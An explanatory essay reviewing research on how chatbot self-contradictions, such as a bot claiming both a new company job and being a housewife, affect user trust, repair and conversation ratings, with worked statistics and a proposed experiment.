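A listener who notices a contradiction may still say nothing about it. *We're running out of fuel*, a study of why people leave miscommunication unrepaired, identifies three factors: whether they are aware of the problem, the downsides of leaving it, and the downsides of fixing it.

In one of its examples, a café customer orders English breakfast tea. The server asks, "That was Earl Grey?" and the customer says, "Right." The customer may not care much which tea arrives, or may not think the mistake is worth correcting. Taken literally, "Right" contradicts the order, but it does no harm because both people now expect the same tea.

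The paper's title comes from the crash of Avianca Flight 52 in January 1990. The first officer told air traffic control in New York, "We're running out of fuel," but the crew didn't use the standard words for an emergency, so the controllers didn't realize how serious the situation was. Both sides had a strong reason to fix the misunderstanding, but people can't repair a problem they don't know exists, and neither side recognized this one in time.

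Politeness discourages repair. People often chat mainly to build or maintain a relationship, and questioning what someone has said can get in the way. Roberts and colleagues think this may be why detection was lowest face to face, where the social pressure was greatest. Hauser's *Avoiding initiation of repair in L2 conversations-for-learning* describes a native English speaker who went along with a learner's apparent misunderstandings, at least briefly, instead of correcting them.

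People can also correct each other without drawing attention to it, which Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe as "embedded" correction. In one case, a customer used the wrong term for part of a product, the salesman used the right one in his reply, and the customer adopted it. A listener who has heard that the speaker's sister is in Leeds, and also that she is in York, could ask, "How does she like York?" The speaker can then confirm York or correct it without anyone mentioning the contradiction.

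Listeners can also resolve a contradiction in their heads by choosing a charitable interpretation, one that makes the speaker sensible and consistent where the words allow it. Ana could have assumed that Ben meant he never drinks coffee at home, and said nothing. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that expecting speakers to be relevant, which normally helps people understand each other, also leads them to explain incoherence away.

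A charitable reading saves time, but it can leave a misunderstanding in place. If Ben does drink coffee at home and had exaggerated at lunch, Ana now believes something false about him, though this may never matter. Albert and de Ruiter point out that people generally carry on as though they understand each other until someone signals otherwise, even if they later turn out to have understood different things.

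### When people pursue a contradiction

People are less forgiving of contradictions when the conversation's purpose depends on getting something right. Clark and Brennan mention lawyers and witnesses trying to establish the identity of a person or thing in court. If a witness says a car was blue and later says it was green, a lawyer has good reason to ask which it was. The lawyer also has less reason than a friend to keep the conversation pleasant, and a transcript may show exactly what the witness said.

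Similarly, in an argument between friends, someone trying to win may treat a contradiction as a weakness in the other person's case and reject the kind of explanation that Ana accepted from Ben. Albert and de Ruiter note that stopping a conversation to announce a misunderstanding and sort it out can itself start an argument.

In everyday talk, a contradiction usually doesn't end the conversation, because the listener may miss it, excuse it, or ask about it and get a reasonable explanation. It is most likely to end the conversation if the listener notices it, cares about it and can't find an innocent reading, and the speaker can't or won't explain it. Even if the conversation continues, the listener might be slightly less inclined to believe the speaker's next story. The experiments on incoherence can't show how often this happens, because they measured whether people noticed a problem, not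 what they thought of their partner afterwards.

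## Why a chatbot's contradiction may be harder to recover from

Ben could clear up his remark about the espresso because he knows whether he drinks coffee at home. A chatbot that contradicts itself about its own life has no real experience to draw on to clear up the contradiction, which is the main reason to think its contradiction could do more harm than a friend's. The harm also depends on what the user expects, notices and does next.

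The conversation about the job in Nagoya, which Higashinaka and colleagues use to illustrate self-contradiction, is a useful test. The bot begins by saying it comes from Chita, in Aichi prefecture, which the user calls a nice place. The bot then says it has just joined a company in Nagoya, also in Aichi, but when the user asks about the job, it answers, "I'm a house wife."

The argument that this reply breaks the conversation has five steps:

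1. The user expects the bot's claims to fit together, as a person's would.
2. The user notices that they don't.
3. The user can't tell which claim to believe, so there is nothing to build the next turn on.
4. The user concludes that the bot doesn't understand what it is saying, and doubts its other statements too.
5. The user challenges the bot, and it fails to put things right.

The argument can fail at any of its five steps. If each step happened 80 percent of the time when the previous ones had, only about a third of contradictions would lead to all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But some kinds of damage don't require all five.

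### Four meanings of "break"

People who say that a contradiction breaks a conversation could mean any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | In the housewife conversation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A stumble in the next turn | The user asks, "A housewife? At a company?" | The user notices and is unsure what to believe |
| A change of topic | The user stops asking about work and asks about Nagoya | The user notices and doesn't think the answer is worth pursuing |
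| The end of the conversation | The user closes the chat | Usually, the user also thinks that going on is pointless |
| A lasting loss of trust | The user comes back the next day but no longer believes the bot | The user notices and doubts the bot's other statements |

One of these outcomes doesn't necessarily lead to another. A user can stop believing a bot and still enjoy chatting with it, or leave for reasons unrelated to the contradiction.

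Researchers sometimes treat contradiction as one of a chatbot's milder failures. *DIAL* (2025), which describes a method for simulating the users of a support chatbot, lists self-contradiction as a cause of confusion, and repetitive questions and ignored requests to end the session as causes of frustration. A confused user may only need a clarification.

People who end a conversation don't always give up on the chatbot. Ten of the 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) complained that chatbots lost the context of a conversation. When their attempts to fix this failed, some started a new chat, others switched to a different model, and several inexperienced users gave up. Most of the interviewees had a task to finish, which gave them a reason to try again that someone chatting for fun may not have.

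### Whether users expect consistency

Nie and colleagues base their claim about expectations on Nass and Moon (2000), who argued that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. The user in the housewife conversation seems to do this by asking what kind of job the bot has, a question that makes sense only if the bot could have one. The user may just be playing along, though.

People may still expect less of a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's reactions to a human partner and to an artificial one that performed equally well. On average, people's trust in the partner and satisfaction with the interaction were about the same in both cases, but they considered the artificial partners less competent and held them less responsible for what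 happened. A user might therefore expect a bot to be consistent but blame it less when it isn't. The studies in the statistical analysis date from 2003 to 2024, so they offer little evidence about how people react to the latest models.

Users' expectations can also change during a conversation. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes chatbots that imitated human typing, including hesitations and self-corrections. The paper suggests that once people realize a chatbot is a machine, they start judging it by how helpful, fast and accurate it is. A job in Nagoya wasn't helping the user with anything, so losing it may not matter much by this standard.

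Some users would object to the bot's claim to have a job even without a contradiction. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), five of 22 participants objected when a human-like chatbot named Day described itself performing physical actions. Users like these would probably have stopped believing the bot's account of its life when it mentioned the company.

Users who expect little of a chatbot are less shocked when it contradicts itself, but they can also be quicker to conclude that it doesn't understand anything. They already suspect this, whereas a user who believes in the bot's character may look for an innocent explanation.

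### Whether users notice

This contradiction is hard to miss because only the user's question, which is about the job, separates the two claims. If the bot had mentioned the company 20 turns earlier, the user might easily have forgotten it, since people overlook much stranger things in conversation.

Even a contradiction within one paragraph often has little effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers came with explanations written by ChatGPT, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

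Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83 percent of the time when its explanation was consistent, 70 percent when it was contradictory, and about 73 percent when there was no explanation. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but participants still accepted the answer most of the time.

Some of them presumably missed the contradiction, and others may have noticed it and still thought the answer was right. The experiment can't separate the two. The contradictory explanations were also for three specific questions, so the questions may account for part of the difference.

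### Whether the user has anything to build on

The contradiction leaves the user without a follow-up question that doesn't rely on a possibly false claim. Asking what the company makes would assume that the bot works there, and asking what its husband does would assume that it is married. The user could ask the bot to clarify, but this only helps if the answer is more reliable than the two claims.

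People can sometimes recover from a chatbot's contradiction when they are asking factual questions. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. One person wanted to know whether Tesla released its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The person noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds checking individual details, and reached the correct answer.

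That approach worked because Tesla did release a car in a particular year. The housewife bot has no actual job, so no amount of questioning will reveal one. At most, the questions can settle which story the bot will tell from now on.

Casual conversation often doesn't even need that. The user could ask what there is to see on the Chita peninsula, and the answer wouldn't depend on where the bot works. A generous user might also assume that the bot was a housewife until it joined the company.

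People also tolerate variation in details that matter less to them. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people several answers to the same question, such as whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why. Some said that differing explanations didn't lower their trust in the system, because the main answer stayed the same. Only five people answered that question, and differing explanations aren't necessarily contradictory. Still, a contradiction probably matters more when it affects what the user wanted to know. The user here had just asked about the job, so the contradiction will probably disrupt the conversation somewhat, but there are still plenty of other things to talk about.

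### Whether the doubt spreads

When a person gives two incompatible accounts of her job, a listener may think that she is joking, lying or confused. Each explanation assumes that she has a real situation. A chatbot's user may instead conclude that neither account describes anything real. The same would then be true of what the chatbot said about its home in Chita, and perhaps of everything else it has said. Nie and colleagues observe that contradictions support the argument that such models don't really understand what they are saying.

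How much a contradiction should change a user's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose a user thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a bot keeps track of its claims. Suppose also that a bot that keeps track contradicts itself in one reply in 100, and a bot that doesn't does so in one in 20. After one contradiction, Bayes' rule gives:

4/1 × (0.01 / 0.05) = 4/5

The user's confidence falls from 80 to about 44 percent. Consistent replies restore it only slowly, because even the careless bot is consistent 95 percent of the time. Each consistent reply multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the user would need about 39 of them to get back to 4 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why trust lost in one reply could take many more to regain. By the same calculation, a user who started at 10 percent confidence would fall to about 2 percent, and would probably behave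 much as before.

In experiments, people often seem more forgiving than this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them, then rated its reliability on a seven-point scale. An assistant with a helpful record scored 4.1, one with a mixed record 3.9 and one with an unhelpful record 2.5, so occasional failures among good answers did little damage compared with steady failure. The failures were bad advice rather than contradictions, so this is only indirect evidence that people would excuse the housewife remark.

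People also differ in how much errors reduce their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 49 percent of participants said that experiences with hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in language models, 20 percent said they trusted the models slightly less, and 31 percent said much less. Some people in the last group hadn't known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. This fits the calculation above, since an error is most informative to someone who didn't expect it.

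Distrust also depends on the type of error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to comment on errors in imagined conversations. About 9 percent of the reactions expressed distrust when a chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, compared with about 18 percent when it cited an article that didn't exist. The housewife remark may be closer to the invented article, because the user can see that the bot made up at least one of its claims about itself.

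A single contradiction gives the user a reason to doubt the chatbot, but not always a strong one. Repeated contradictions are harder to excuse. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) argues that inconsistent behavior makes it hard for people to judge accurately what a system can do, and that this will probably reduce their trust over time. The paper doesn't measure the effect, but the reasoning is plausible.

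### Whether the bot can repair the error

A current language model can apologize, explain itself and offer a new answer within seconds, but the new answer may not fix the problem. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond when a user objects with remarks such as "That's baseless." One of the 14 models then classified the 32,340 replies.

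The models responded warmly to the user in 85 percent of the replies, for example by apologizing or offering praise, but kept their original claim in 65 percent. They explicitly apologized in a third of the replies, and kept the claim in 59 percent of those. They replaced the claim with a different one in only 1.5 percent of replies. The exact percentages are uncertain because even human judges often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it.

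It makes sense to keep a claim that was right, and an apology can then be simple politeness. But the housewife bot has made two claims that contradict each other. If it apologized and repeated that it is a housewife, the job in Nagoya would still be unexplained. To repair the contradiction, the bot has to withdraw at least one claim or explain how both could be true.

### Experiments on apologies and corrections

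When a chatbot does correct itself, people seem to respond well. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly bot that asked about their day. Drew then made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

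All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally, but they had different effects on Drew's reputation. On seven-point scales, participants rated it as follows:

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Several people in the first group took the correction as a sign of honesty. But in the group that heard from Dr. Kerry, one participant saw Drew's earlier friendliness as a reason for distrust, deciding that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

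The experiment doesn't show that self-correction fully restores trust, because Sen and Lee didn't measure trust before the error or include a group that received no correction. Drew also brought up its error before anyone had complained. People prefer to correct themselves too, but the housewife bot would first have to notice its contradiction. Drew could point to evidence about spinach, but no evidence outside the conversation could settle which of its claims the housewife bot should keep.

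How the bot apologizes for the error also matters. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants pairs of apologies and asked which they preferred. One type just said sorry, one explained the cause of the error, and one expressed sympathy. Participants liked explanations best overall and the bare apology least, but for the invented article, participants didn't clearly prefer any type.

Explanations can also backfire. About 12 percent of the people who rejected an explanation said it made excuses or shifted the blame. The housewife bot could easily give the same impression if it blamed its training data. The study can't show whether an apology saves a conversation, because each imagined exchange ended with a successful correction and a satisfied user.

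Some evidence comes from ordinary use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the best predictor of whether a student would use it more the following week. The apologies may not have caused the increase, since a student has to be fairly engaged to point out an error. The logs came from only 36 students and ended in January 2024, so the models are old.

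Research on robots has looked more closely at repeated errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective ways to regain trust. Promises to do better can backfire if the robot fails again. According to the review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies and explanations lose their effect as failures accumulate, and denying the error can be worse than saying nothing.

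The robot studies differ on where a machine should place the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports good results when a robot takes responsibility, while *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances worked best and admitting a lack of integrity worked worst. The machine's appearance may explain some of the difference. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which human-like machines regained more trust by accepting blame, and machine-like ones by placing it elsewhere. A bot that calls itself a housewife presents itself as human, so it should probably accept the blame. But to do so honestly, it would have to admit that it made things up, which sounds more like a lack of integrity than a technical fault.

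### Three ways the conversation could continue

Suppose first that the user ignores the contradiction and asks whether Nagoya gets hot in summer. The bot says it does, and they talk about the weather. At most, the conversation has changed topic. But the bot has withdrawn neither claim, so the problem may return if the user later asks how work is going.

In a second version, the user says, "I thought you'd just joined a company." The bot could repair the contradiction by replying, "I should have said that I was a housewife until last month. I work in the accounts office now." The new story is coherent, and the user can ask about the office. But the bot has invented more details, which it may contradict later.

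A more honest repair would be, "Sorry, those two answers don't fit together. I'm a chatbot, so I don't have a job or a family." This withdraws both claims and leaves little to contradict. It also reveals that the home in Chita was invented, which confirms the suspicion that the bot's stories had no basis. A user who wanted information about Aichi might appreciate the honesty, but one who was enjoying the character might lose interest.

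In the third version, the bot answers the same challenge with, "I'm so sorry for the confusion! I've never worked for a company." It apologizes, but it contradicts its earlier claim instead of withdrawing it. Ben and Ana had no record of what he said at lunch, but this user can scroll up and read the bot's exact words. If the user quotes them and the bot replies that it loves its new job, the user has no reason to expect a better answer next. All five steps have now happened, and the user may well close the chat. The last two replies probably did more damage than the housewife remark.

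### Casual chat, companionship and advice

Little is at stake in casual chat. The user can laugh at the mistake, change the subject or leave, and losing trust in the bot's stories has few consequences if the user never meant to rely on them.

A companion chatbot's stories matter more because they are part of a relationship. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen had experienced conflict with the companion, and seven had broken up with it. Breaks in continuity, such as lost memories and changes after an update, were a major cause. One man didn't bother to tell his companion about an argument with his mother because "her context keeps breaking" and he would have had to explain everything again.

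In this case the user lost confidence in the companion without ending the relationship. Seven people did break up with a companion, but five of them later went back to it. Some returned because they were lonely, which doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it again.

Other research on companions describes similar reactions. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a partner whose memory fails becomes "a stranger wearing a familiar name". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that users worried about their companions' personalities drifting even when the model version hadn't changed. Forgetting and personality changes aren't themselves contradiction errors, but a user would probably find it just as unsettling if a companion that had talked about its office for months called itself a housewife. The same contradiction from a stranger in a casual chat would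 cast doubt on only a few minutes of conversation.

A user who asks a chatbot for advice may have to resolve a contradiction before acting on the advice. If a chatbot says to take a pill before meals and later says to take it after meals, the patient can't just change the subject. People seem to recognize that some errors matter more than others. In the survey on hallucinations, 11 percent said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for instance when making an important decision.

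On the other hand, advice is often easier to check than a bot's life story, because users can consult a leaflet or a pharmacist. When Alnasser and colleagues challenged models' health advice, 57 percent of the replies deferred to an outside authority such as a doctor, compared with 6 percent when they challenged answers to factual questions.

Losing trust can also protect the user if the advice is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 30 percent of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 17 percent if the explanation was consistent. A patient who notices the contradiction about the pill, closes the chat and calls a pharmacist is better off than one who never notices it.

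## How much damage contradictions do

Contradictions look fairly harmless when outside judges assess how hard a single reply would be to answer, but more serious when users rate a whole conversation. The best evidence of both kinds comes from outdated chatbots. Studies of how people react to newer language models mostly don't separate contradictions from other faults.

### Contradictions and breakdown labels

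In *Fatal or not?*, Higashinaka and colleagues studied which errors make a conversation hard to continue. They had found 17 error types in annotators' comments on the Japanese chats. For each type, they compared the replies that had drawn at least one such comment with the replies that hadn't, and calculated how far this difference accounted for the number of annotators, out of 24, who saw a full breakdown.

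Their measure was the correlation ratio, η:

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the number of full-breakdown labels for reply i, and ȳ is the average over all replies. The numerator uses two groups of replies, one with the comment and one without, where group g has n_g replies and an average of ȳ_g labels. η is 0 if the groups have the same average and 1 if the group exactly predicts the number of labels. η² is the share of the variation in labels that the error type accounts for.

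| Error type | η | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Not understandable | 0.38 | 14% |
| Ignore user question | 0.37 | 14% |
| Unclear intention | 0.36 | 13% |
| Ignore user utterance | 0.24 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 0.14 | 2% |
| Repetition | 0.11 | 1% |
| Topic-change error | 0.06 | Under 1% |

Contradiction ranked eleventh of the 17 error types. Higashinaka and colleagues concluded that three errors can be fatal to a conversation: replies that nobody can understand, ignored questions and unclear intentions. Their scheme puts contradictions and ignored questions in the same broad family, but ignored questions were much more closely linked to breakdown. This makes sense, because a contradictory reply such as "I'm a house wife" still gives the user an answer to respond to.

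The 0.14 compares contradictions with other faulty replies, though, so it doesn't measure how much worse a contradictory reply is than a consistent one. The annotators labeled 1,000 replies, but the calculation used only the 556 in which at least one annotator saw a full breakdown and left a comment explaining it. This excluded nearly all the good replies, as well as any contradictory reply that every annotator found easy to answer.

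A rare error also gets a lower η than a common one that is equally serious. If a share p of the replies has a certain error, and those replies average d standard deviations more breakdown labels than the rest, then:

η = d × √(p(1 − p))

There were 107 comments about contradictions and 194 about replies that were "not understandable". If each comment of a given type concerned a different reply, p is 0.19 and d is about 0.36 for contradictions, and p is 0.35 and d is about 0.80 for "not understandable". The rarity of contradictions therefore explains only a little of the gap, and annotators seem to have found incomprehensible replies harder to continue from than contradictory ones.

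All the correlations may also be somewhat too high. When 20 annotators mark a reply as a breakdown, all 20 have a reason to comment on it, so any given type of comment is more likely to appear than when only one annotator marks it.

### What users say next

See and Manning studied American Alexa customers who chose to talk to the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal in 2019 and 2020 and could leave whenever they liked. An annotator read 100 randomly chosen replies from the bot's neural component, without seeing how the user had responded, and found an error in 53 of them.

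Users expressed dissatisfaction in their next utterance in only 8 of those 53 cases (15 percent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 27 percent. See and Manning defined dissatisfaction broadly, to include asking what the bot meant, changing the subject and ending the chat. Some users tried to help, including one who explained to the bot that cleaning your room means picking things up and putting them away.

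The study grouped self-contradictions with other "logical errors". To find out which errors users minded most, See and Manning collected 100 examples of each of eight kinds of dissatisfaction and compared them with the random sample. They used logistic regression, in which an error with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a given kind of dissatisfaction by e^β when the other listed problems stay the same.

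Repetition was the error users tolerated least. It significantly predicted six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction, and its coefficient for users asking to stop was 1.34, which multiplies the odds by about 3.8. Logical errors were the only bot errors that didn't significantly predict any kind of dissatisfaction. Their coefficient for users asking to stop was 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and chance could easily explain a difference that small. See and Manning suggest that logical errors rarely derail a conversation completely because they tend to occur in replies that are otherwise on topic.

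Earlier dissatisfaction mattered at least as much as most errors. If a user had already complained and the bot had failed to deal with it, the odds that the user would ask to stop were about four times as high, and the odds of criticism were more than five times as high. A contradiction could therefore do more harm in a conversation that had already gone badly. However, some of this pattern may only reflect differences between users, since people who complain easily are likely to complain more than once.

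The discussions were also short, averaging 2.75 bot utterances, which left little room for contradictions. The researchers had kept them short after noticing that longer ones tended to go wrong. They also looked only at the user's next utterance, so they would have missed someone who didn't mention the contradiction but trusted the bot less afterward.

### Ratings of whole conversations

The ABC-Eval study provides the best evidence that contradictions matter. Finch and colleagues had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations with four chatbots from around 2021. Each conversation lasted at least 30 turns, or about 15 replies from the bot. The students rated each conversation's quality from 1 to 5, and other people later labeled the errors. Using different people helps because someone who has just marked three contradictions might give the conversation a low rating for that reason alone.

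The researchers predicted the student's rating from the share of a bot's replies that contained each type of error. Self-contradiction, partner contradiction and redundancy were all substantially related to quality, as were relevance and emotional understanding. The amount of factual knowledge the bot showed made little difference.

"Substantially" is relative here. *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (Finch, 2024) plots the share of variation in quality that each label explains on a scale marked up to 0.10, so even the best single label explained only around a tenth of it.

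Finch and colleagues also tested whether each label improved the prediction beyond what the others contributed. They started with all 16 labels and repeatedly removed the one whose loss weakened the prediction least. They did this once for the ratings and once for the students' choices between pairs of conversations. Self-contradiction was among the last three labels left both times, so it carried information that the other labels didn't.

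Finch names partner contradiction as one of the strongest predictors of quality on its own, but it dropped out much earlier than self-contradiction in both analyses. A likely reason is that a bot which misremembers what the user said may also seem inattentive or unsympathetic, and other labels already cover those faults.

These results allow a rough estimate of what one self-contradiction might cost. Suppose the label explained a full tenth of the variation in ratings, and that ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that 5 percent of replies were self-contradictions, independently of each other. Then:

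- Correlation between contradictions and rating: √0.10 ≈ 0.32
- Standard deviation of contradictions per conversation: √(15 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84
- Difference in rating per contradiction: 0.32 × 1 / 0.84 ≈ 0.4 points

A conversation that would have earned a 4 would get about 3.6. This drop could be an overestimate, because a tenth is a generous assumption and because a bot that contradicts itself probably has other faults that lower its rating. It could also be an underestimate, because annotators agreed less about self-contradictions than about almost any other label, and unreliable labels make a real relationship look weaker.

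The ratings can't show whether contradictions make people leave, since the students had to complete 30 turns.

### How many conversations contain a contradiction

At an assumed rate of 5 percent per reply, the chance that a conversation with 15 independent replies contains at least one self-contradiction is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A bot can be consistent in 19 replies out of 20 and still contradict itself in more than half of its conversations. That share depends heavily on how often its replies contain contradictions. Finch and colleagues later examined 1,634 of the ABC-Eval replies that two people had each labeled. One round of labels contained 101 self-contradictions, or about 6.2 percent of replies. At that rate, a conversation would have a 62 percent chance of containing at least one. Counting only the 45 or so replies that both people labeled as self-contradictions would lower the chance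 to about 34 percent.

In her dissertation, Finch puts the total, including partner contradictions, at about 10 percent of replies, which would mean that 79 percent of conversations contained at least one. All these per-conversation figures are probably somewhat high because contradictions tend to cluster. A bot that has confused its own job with the user's may repeat the mistake several times in one chat and never make it in the next.

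The arithmetic makes it hard to believe that one contradiction usually ruins a conversation. Suppose that every conversation with a self-contradiction got the lowest rating, 1, and every other conversation got a perfect 5. With 54 percent of conversations affected, the average would be about 2.8:

0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 5 ≈ 2.8

In Finch and colleagues' pilot study, students gave the same four bots average ratings between 3.3 and 4.1. The pilot had only ten conversations per bot, so these averages aren't precise. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a typical contradiction breaks a conversation, especially since the bots made many other mistakes too. Students may have missed many of the contradictions, but a contradiction the user doesn't notice hasn't broken the conversation either.

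### Reactions to newer language models

In some recent studies, users themselves report whether a reply dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) analyzed 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 percent came right after such a reply. The conversations come from a collection published in 2024, so the models are older than the study.

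Saito and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out those messages. The best methods scored about 33 percent, on a scale where random guessing would score 17.8 percent and a perfect program 100 percent. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 percent when it saw only the user's message. People's next messages therefore show some sign of dissatisfaction, but not much. In one case, a user replied only "SHORTER" to an Instagram bio that ChatGPT had written for a shop selling Apple Watches.

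This suggests that See and Manning's 15 percent misses some users who were annoyed but didn't show it. It doesn't indicate how many of them were annoyed by a contradiction, because Saito and colleagues treat dissatisfying replies as a single group. Their method also needs a message after the reply, so it can't detect annoyance in users who left without sending one.

In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) closely examined 24 real chatbot conversations, found by searching a large collection, in which a user stayed and pursued an error over several turns. The title comes from a user who wanted a link to a laptop support page. ChatGPT kept apologizing and supplying broken links. The user reported the problem, asked again, and finally complained that they would have to find the page themselves.

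Other users told the bot that its statements conflicted with what they knew, or asked whether it had made something up. Some tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, which suggests that one error had made them doubt the rest of what it said. But Erdal chose conversations in which users persisted, so the sample can't show how common these reactions are. The errors were also factual mistakes rather than contradictions.

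People say that consistency matters to them. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a university student told interviewers, "If it gives more consistent answers, you can trust it better." Another student said that ChatGPT was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but this complaint about reliability could also apply to a chatbot that never contradicts itself.

The experimental evidence is less clear. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showing people several answers to the same question had no statistically significant effect on how they perceived the system, although some participants used the extra answers to check whether the model was consistent. But seeing variation when you expect it is different from catching a chatbot in a contradiction.

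The tone of a reply may also affect how much damage a contradiction does. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment in which 224 people used a language model that either did or didn't adapt to their opinions. Adapting increased trust when the model's tone was neutral, but reduced it when the model also paid compliments, because the model then seemed less authentic. Users might also forgive a plainly worded change of position more readily than one that comes with flattery. The experiment didn't test this, since a model can agree with a user without contradicting anything it said earlier.

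### Why the results differ

The main studies measured different kinds of harm in very different systems:

| Study | System | Who judged the harm | What they judged | Result for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higashinaka and colleagues | A Japanese chatbot from before the neural era | Outside annotators | How hard it was to continue after one reply | Weak link to breakdown |
| See and Manning | A small neural voice chatbot | Users, through their next utterance | One reply | No clear effect of logical errors, which include self-contradictions |
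| Finch and colleagues | Four chatbots from around 2021 | Users, through ratings | The whole conversation | Lower quality |
| Saito and colleagues | ChatGPT | Users, through their own reports | One reply | Not separated from other causes |

Much of the disagreement disappears if a contradiction harms the user's overall impression of the conversation more than it harms the next turn. A user can easily respond to "I'm a house wife", if only by asking about the company the bot said it had joined. An annotator would then not see a full breakdown, and the user might not express dissatisfaction. But the user may still remember the contradiction twenty turns later and rate the conversation lower.

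The system's fluency matters too. About 19 percent of the labels in the Japanese chats were for full breakdowns, and annotators often couldn't tell what the system meant. In ABC-Eval, less than 1 percent of replies were hard to interpret. An error that almost never happens can't explain why one conversation was better than another, so the remaining errors, including contradictions, account for more of the difference. Contradictions could therefore have become a better predictor of quality even if each one bothered people no more than before.

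The choice of judges probably explains less. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had four groups evaluate the same four chatbots. Numerical ratings varied little between groups, though people with different levels of chatbot expertise disagreed in some respects. Choices between pairs of conversations varied more by group. But all four groups evaluated the chatbots at researchers' request, whereas the Alexa customers just wanted to chat.

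None of these studies shows that contradictions cause the harm. The contradictions arose naturally, not by experimental design, and whatever caused them may also have caused other faults in the same conversation. For example, a student might have given a low rating because the bot was dull, and an annotator might then have found two contradictions that the student never noticed.

### Testing a single contradiction

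Researchers could settle whether contradictions cause damage by inserting one into otherwise identical conversations. A bot might tell every participant that it grew up with two brothers. Ten turns later, when asked about its childhood, it would tell half the participants, chosen at random, that it was an only child and the other half that its brothers used to tease it. Any later difference between the groups would then come from the contradiction.

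The two replies would have to be equally relevant and interesting, or the experiment would partly measure those differences. Another group could hear a repeated or irrelevant reply at the same point, to test whether those errors really are worse. Participants should be free to leave without losing their pay. The researchers should wait until the end to ask whether people noticed anything odd, since asking earlier would prompt them to look for errors.

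Several experiments come close to measuring the damage a contradiction does. Sen and Lee planted one false statement in a friendly chat with their bot, Drew, and varied who corrected it. One participant who heard the correction from Drew said it had reinforced their trust, while people who heard it from another source described lasting damage. But every participant encountered the error, so there was no error-free group for comparison. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did compare contradictory explanations with consistent ones, but the two kinds of explanation accompanied different questions. Roberts, Galantucci and Langstein planted odd messages in conversations between people, but they measured whether anyone noticed, not how the messages affected the conversation.

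A much older experiment, which Erdal describes, suggests that contradictions could do little damage. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel told participants that they were trying out a new kind of psychotherapy and had them ask yes-or-no questions about personal matters. The replies were random, so two questions that called for the same answer would have received different ones about half the time, and some of the advice was probably contradictory. Participants still treated the replies as real answers and often explained what the therapist had meant. But they believed they were talking to a therapist, and a chatbot's users may be less forgiving.

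A study needs more participants to detect an effect on whether people leave the conversation than to detect an effect on their ratings. If a contradiction lowers ratings by 0.4 points and ratings have a standard deviation of one point, about 100 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of finding the effect at the usual significance level. If 10 percent of people would leave soon after a consistent reply and 15 percent after a contradictory one, the study would need nearly 700 people per group for the same chance. A study of ordinary size could therefore find that a contradiction lowers ratings but miss a real increase in how many people leave.
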